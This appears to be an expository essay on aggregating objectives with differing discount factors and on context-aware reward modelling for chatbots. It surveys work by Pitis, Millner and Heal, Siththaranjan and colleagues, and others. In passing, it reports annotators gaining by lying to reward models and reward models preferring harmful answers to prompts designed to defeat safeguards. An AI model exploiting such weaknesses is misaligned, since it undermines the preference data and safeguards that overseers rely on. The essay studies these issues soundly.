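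When the discount factors are fixed, the agent only needs to keep track of the time, because the weights depend on nothing else. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis (2019) with the argument that a fixed discount factor can't express every preference we might consider rational, so discounting should be able to depend on states and actions. If it does, the agent also has to keep track of which states it has passed through.

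Bahmani and colleagues prove that for fixed discount factors the best strategy needs only a step counter and that a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. They tested their method on problems with up to 100,000 states. Finding the best strategy that uses no memory is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In the hotel example, the best fixed choice yields 13.5 million, and expanding with a probability of one quarter each year yields about 13.7 million (the paper gives the two probabilities the wrong way round). Both are below the 14.1 million that the owners can get with a step counter that counts to two.

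Their efficiency result requires discount factors that are not too close together. With factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, for example, the agent can take 762 steps to settle into its long-run strategy. They also take the equally weighted sum as given. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies welfare criteria to the control of systems with many agents, still lists differing time preferences among its open challenges.

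### The earlier result in economics

Economists had found much the same conflict before Pitis. In Jackson and Yariv's example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8, and they choose together by adding their utilities. Ten units each today are worth 20 in total, and 15 units each tomorrow are worth 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv prove that whenever discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent must follow one member's preferences alone.

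This sounds worse than Pitis's theorem, which leaves a way to avoid a dictator. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, trace the difference to how consistency is defined. They call a group time consistent if its best plan today is still its best plan tomorrow, and time invariant if it ranks possible futures the same way whatever the date. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes both. Without time invariance, which corresponds to the Markovian requirement in Pitis's proof, a group can be consistent without a dictator.

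Millner and Heal also prove that a weighted sum is time consistent if and only if each person's weight is multiplied by that person's discount factor at every step. Pitis published the same solution five years later and cites neither paper. But he derives the weighted sum from conditions on choices under risk, whereas Millner and Heal assume it, and his theorem applies to agents whose actions change the state of the world.

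Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose payments for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters were biased towards the present and fewer than 2 percent were consistent. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made each choice only once, whereas a test of consistency would require paying out the first instalment and then asking them to choose again. They also point to a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014), which strongly rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for weights that change over time.

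### Whose patience prevails

Under Pitis's scheme, the most patient objective eventually gets almost all the weight. In the procrastination example, play has less than 0.3 percent of the total after ten days. The blog post *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* objects that holding a person to today's weights soon amounts to forgetting about short-term pleasures altogether. It suggests giving both objectives the same discount factor, but in this example the agent would then never work, because play gives more reward per day. Its other suggestion is to choose a reward that roughly keeps the person's present mix of work and pleasure. This makes sense if a low discount factor for play reflects an impulse and the person will still want some leisure next month.

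When several people's objectives are combined, a small patient minority can end up with most of the weight. If people with a discount factor of 0.99 start with one percent of the weight and the rest belongs to people with a discount factor of 0.95, the minority has more than half after 112 steps. Anyone who wants influence over the distant future therefore has a reason to claim to be patient, much as voters in the 2020 model have a reason to exaggerate their experience.

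The scheme also gives the first decision-maker authority over all later ones. Suppose two copies of the procrastinating agent are switched on a day apart. They face the same future with the same objectives, but today the older one works and the younger one plays because their weights were first set on different days.

Millner and Heal describe a case where the starting date should matter. Ada and Bertha, twins aged 60, inherit a fortune, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends her share quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner would ignore the past and take some of Bertha's savings to make the twins equal again. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha, so here the original division should stand. In their other case, a country discovers oil and each generation must decide how much to extract. The people who first set the weights will die, and later citizens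 will have had no say in them. Millner and Heal expect each generation to decide by its own views, but don't claim that it should. An AI system that outlives its first users would be in the same position as that country.

Pitis's reply is "historical discounting", which reduces the influence of past preferences as they get older. The harm this does depends on how fast that influence fades. Suppose that each day the agent averages the weights that today's planner and all earlier ones would want, multiplying each planner's influence by h for every day that has passed. With h = 0.9, the procrastinating agent plays for three days, instead of the one it first intended, and then works. If h is two thirds or less, it plays forever.

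## Disagreement that comes from missing context

Pitis's theorem on discounting assumes that the agent already knows each objective. Companies that train chatbots have to learn objectives from annotators, who say which of two answers they prefer. The companies use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, a 2023 workshop survey by Pitis, lists ambiguous preferences as one of three broad ways reward models fail. Two annotators who make the same comparison agree only about 65 percent of the time, according to measurements cited in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024).

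Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. One answer explains the physics of sunlight, and another starts with an imagined flashlight. The first is better for someone who wants a scientific answer and the second for a five-year-old, but the user hasn't said who will read the answer. Two annotators may agree on which answer suits which reader and still choose differently because they assumed different readers. Pitis and Zhang's voter weights would not help, since a physicist knows no more than anyone else about who the reader is.

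Pitis and colleagues describe the problem using Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgments, which are supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They think many comparisons, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments. A doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question, and good advice about etiquette varies from place to place. Annotators have to guess who the user is and where they live, and the reward model learns these guesses along with the annotators' preferences.

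### Identifying the context first

The 2024 paper proposes identifying the context, then judging the answers within it. Context means any information about the user, purpose or criteria that settles which answer is better. If several contexts are possible, the model can judge the answers in each and average the results.

Call the scientific answer A and the flashlight answer B. Suppose 60 percent of users want a scientific answer and prefer A by 4 units of utility, while 40 percent are asking for a young child and prefer B by 10. On average, B is better by 1.6 units, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6. In general, if context z has probability p(z) and A is better than B by Δz in that context, the average difference is

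Δ = Σ p(z)Δz.

A model can misjudge the answers within a context, or it can be wrong about how likely each context is. Writing the model's estimates with hats, Pitis and colleagues show that

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δz − Δ̂z| + Σ |Δ̂z||p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum is the error within contexts, weighted by how common each context is. The second is the error in estimating how common they are, weighted by the size of the difference in each context. Suppose the model estimates the two differences as 3 and −9 and estimates that 70 percent of users want a scientific answer. Its average is −0.6, which is off by 1.0, and the bound is 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2. It still chooses B. A model with no error within either context would choose A if it estimated that more than 71 percent of users wanted the scientific answer.

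If a model judges well once it knows the context, the remaining problem is finding the context. When there is a single true context, a wrong guess does little harm if the two answers compare similarly under the guessed and true contexts, as when a model mistakes a doctor for a nurse. If a model uses no context, all the error comes from judging. A context could also be so specific that it includes which answer is preferred, but finding it would then be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that there is a smooth trade-off between these extremes, and suggest that paying annotators to specify contexts may be better than having them rank answers to ambiguous questions.

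The bound treats the average over contexts as the truth, so it can't show that averaging is the right way to combine them.

### How reward models combine hidden contexts

Standard training already combines contexts without anyone having to choose a rule. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is A's utility minus B's. A difference of 4 units gives a probability of 98.2 percent, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995 percent. In the sky example, users therefore choose A about 59 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.982, plus almost nothing from the others). A reward model that fits these choices scores A higher by 0.36 units, even though B is better by 1.6 on average.

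Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is usually hidden in this sense. They prove that when there is hidden context, unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to each alternative. Stanford University's textbook chapter *Aggregation* also connects the Borda count to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

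The Borda count is majority rule when there are only two answers, but with more it can overrule a majority. Suppose the annotators are the five voters from the first section, three of whom rank the answers A, B, C and two B, C, A. They prefer A to each of the others 60 percent of the time, so A averages 60 percent. They prefer B to A 40 percent of the time and B to C every time, so B averages 70 percent. The reward model therefore scores B highest, but without C it would have scored A above B. Adding an answer to the comparisons can thus change which of two others a chatbot learns to prefer.

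Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by lying. If the three who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 0.4 and A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count amounts to replacing each person's utility for an answer with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the answers. If everyone's utilities are spread evenly over the same range, this changes nothing. Otherwise it often plays down strong preferences. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, US federal aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the students who need it. The researchers don't conclude that expected utility is always better, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could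 be dangerous.

Once the contexts are explicit, a designer can choose a different rule. Pitis and colleagues mention expected utility, citing Harsanyi, and jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. In jury learning, the designer chooses what kinds of people sit on a jury, and a model predicts each juror's judgment and combines the judgments into a verdict. With majority voting, a jury that mirrors the users in the sky example would choose A, and one with twice as many parents of young children as scientific readers would choose B. The jury's makeup shows how much weight each group gets, but someone still has to justify those weights.

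A system doesn't need a rule for combining contexts if it can find out who is asking. Compared with always giving A, always giving B gains 1.6 units per user, while giving each user the suitable answer gains 4. Such rules matter most when the system can't find out, or when the same decision must apply to everyone.

Expected utility also requires knowing how strong preferences are, and choices contain little information about this. In the example, B is better on average only if the second group's preference exceeds 6 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with a preference of 6 units choose against it about once in 400 comparisons, and people with a preference of 10 about once in 22,000. Telling them apart would take about a thousand comparisons within that context. Even then, someone who always chooses the same answer may not care much about it. The problem is worse with hidden contexts.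 Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that binary choices are also not enough for a reward model to adapt to unfamiliar preferences, but that adding response times helps.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer. They used data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 percent of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. A distributional model that judged each answer by the low end of its distribution preferred the harmful answer for 13.4 percent. Pitis and colleagues object that this leaves the context hidden. For the question about the sky, a wide distribution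 would show that people disagree about the flashlight answer, but not whether this user is asking on behalf of a child.

### Whether models use the context they have

The two-step method only works if models use context, and in 2024 there was little data to test whether they do. In the one earlier dataset that included contexts, the better answer was usually better regardless of context. Pitis and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo generate over 20,000 paired examples in which the preferred answer reverses with the context. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay should use nutritional facts and history under one criterion, and consider the economic impact on the food industry under the other. Some contexts state the criterion in a sentence, while others describe a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, from which the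 model has to infer it.

They then fine-tuned a reward model with 7 billion parameters on about 34,000 samples from these examples and another dataset. The first three columns of the table show the percentage of new examples on which each model chose the right answer. For the last column, they took real users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and told the models to rate poor answers higher. A model that followed this instruction should agree with the users much less than half the time.

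| Model | No context | Stated criterion | Scenario | Told to prefer poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 39.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the Mistral model still agreed with the users 64.8 percent of the time, so it largely ignored the instruction. Fine-tuning helped, but both larger models did better on this test.

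The fine-tuned model's score of 98.5 percent overstates its ability, because its training examples came from the same process as the test. GPT-4 Turbo rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, and ties may have lowered its accuracy somewhat. Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from another research group, provides a fairer comparison. The fine-tuned model scored 78.7 percent on it, compared with 67.9 percent before fine-tuning and 64.0 percent for GPT-4 Turbo.

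The gain on real human choices depended on where the context came from. When GPT-4 inferred a context from a Chatbot Arena question and its two answers, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent. When GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, accuracy rose to 90.9 percent, but this figure is too optimistic because such a context can reveal the choice. The benefit of knowing the user's actual context probably lies between these two gains.

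A single context, such as a user profile, may also cover many questions. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. With no profile, the fine-tuned reward model matched 52.8 percent of the five users' choices on average. It matched 63.7 percent with profiles that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 2 choices, 76.2 percent with profiles inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3 percent with the true profiles. Without a profile, it matched 78 percent of the choices of a user who prefers direct, factual answers without conjecture or personal anecdotes, but only 31 percent of another user's. A reward model without context therefore still reflects assumptions about its users, which fit some users much better than others.

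A language model generated these profiles, as well as the answers and labels in the main dataset. Human annotators agreed with at least 95 percent of the labels, but they checked only 100 examples of each type. The dataset is mostly in English and lacks longer conversations. Pitis and colleagues also did not run experiments comparing the Borda rule with expected utility or jury learning, so the advantage they claim for flexible aggregation remains theoretical.

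Others have since developed the idea. *MiCRo* (2025) reuses the preference-reversal data for personalized reward models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) provides the context as example choices that share a criterion. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models using people's histories and stated preferences.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They gave reward models pairs of answers from a user's history, with labels showing which answer the user had chosen. Then they swapped the labels, so the history described someone with the opposite tastes. On average, 85.95 percent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the histories, which raised training accuracy from 48 to 97 percent in one case, but they seem to have relied on clues other than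 the labels, such as which questions the user had asked.

Wang and colleagues solve this by storing the choices in the model's weights. Each choice shifts a small set of weights towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, so swapping the labels exactly reverses the shift. After the swap, 77.81 percent of predictions changed. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.4 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for the same model with the history in its prompt. Pitis and colleagues had avoided the problem by having GPT-4 Turbo turn the choices into a written profile first. A similar method that learns to summarize users in words reached only 51.8 percent in Wang and colleagues' test. But their users were simulated, and their models had at most about a billion parameters, so larger models may use the labels better.

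### One ideal or many standards

Context explains some disagreements, but people who have the same user and purpose in mind can still disagree. In the 2024 paper's model, utility depends only on the answer and the "intent" behind the question. Two annotators with the same intent therefore have the same utilities, and any remaining disagreement is noise. This means a difference in values also counts as noise unless it is included in the intent.

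Pitis also describes the human as a proxy for an ideal. In the same University of Toronto profile, from October 2024, he says that "we're trying to align agents with what humans are trying to align to", which is close to the estimation view of voting.

Pitis makes only some of the connections between his papers explicit. He describes his research as pursuing a single question, and all three papers cite Harsanyi. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) also suggests investigating whether an "objective" time preference exists. But neither this paper nor the 2024 one cites *Objective Social Choice* (2020), and the 2024 paper doesn't cite the 2023 theorem. A reader can infer that the 2020 paper deals with disagreement from unequal evidence and the 2024 paper with disagreement from missing context, but Pitis doesn't present them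 as parts of one theory.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues aim to preserve disagreement by replacing the single reward model with a weighted set of reward functions. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that rank one answer higher equals the fraction of annotators who prefer it. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, the functions that rank A above B should have 60 percent of the weight. They prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators.

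A calibrated set might include functions that almost everyone would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove extreme outliers without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee is loose. Suppose the set's error is 0.01 and even the most representative function disagrees with a random annotator 20 percent of the time. The theorem then covers only functions that disagree with annotators more than 70 percent of the time, and it allows the error to exceed 0.36 after they are removed, while predicting an even split on every pair would keep the error at or below 0.25.

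Halpern and colleagues train a separate chatbot on each function. They suggest showing the user all the answers, combining them into one, picking the chatbot that best fits the user's stated preference, or choosing a chatbot at random according to the weights. Random choice works well for creative tasks, where variety is useful. But for the question about the sky, it would give the scientific answer to 60 percent of the people who ask on behalf of a child. Picking a chatbot to fit the user avoids this, but it requires the context that Pitis wants to identify. Calibration also preserves mistakes. If 40 percent of annotators get a fact wrong, functions with 40 percent of the weight in a calibrated set will get it wrong too. The approach is therefore most convincing when the context is clear and people still disagree about what is good.

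In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject combined preferences altogether as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that combining those preferences may not track anyone's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They also object that current training treats judgments about a particular standard, such as harmlessness, as preferences all things considered. They think an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Different systems could then follow different standards.

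The proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is less opposed to the 2024 paper than it first appears, because a context can be a standard. A reward model that judges accurately by a stated criterion could apply whatever standard the parties agree on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree more sharply with Pitis about his appeal to a single ideal and about expected utility, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. Their proposal still needs a way to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. If the parties vote instead, they will again have to decide how much each vote should count.
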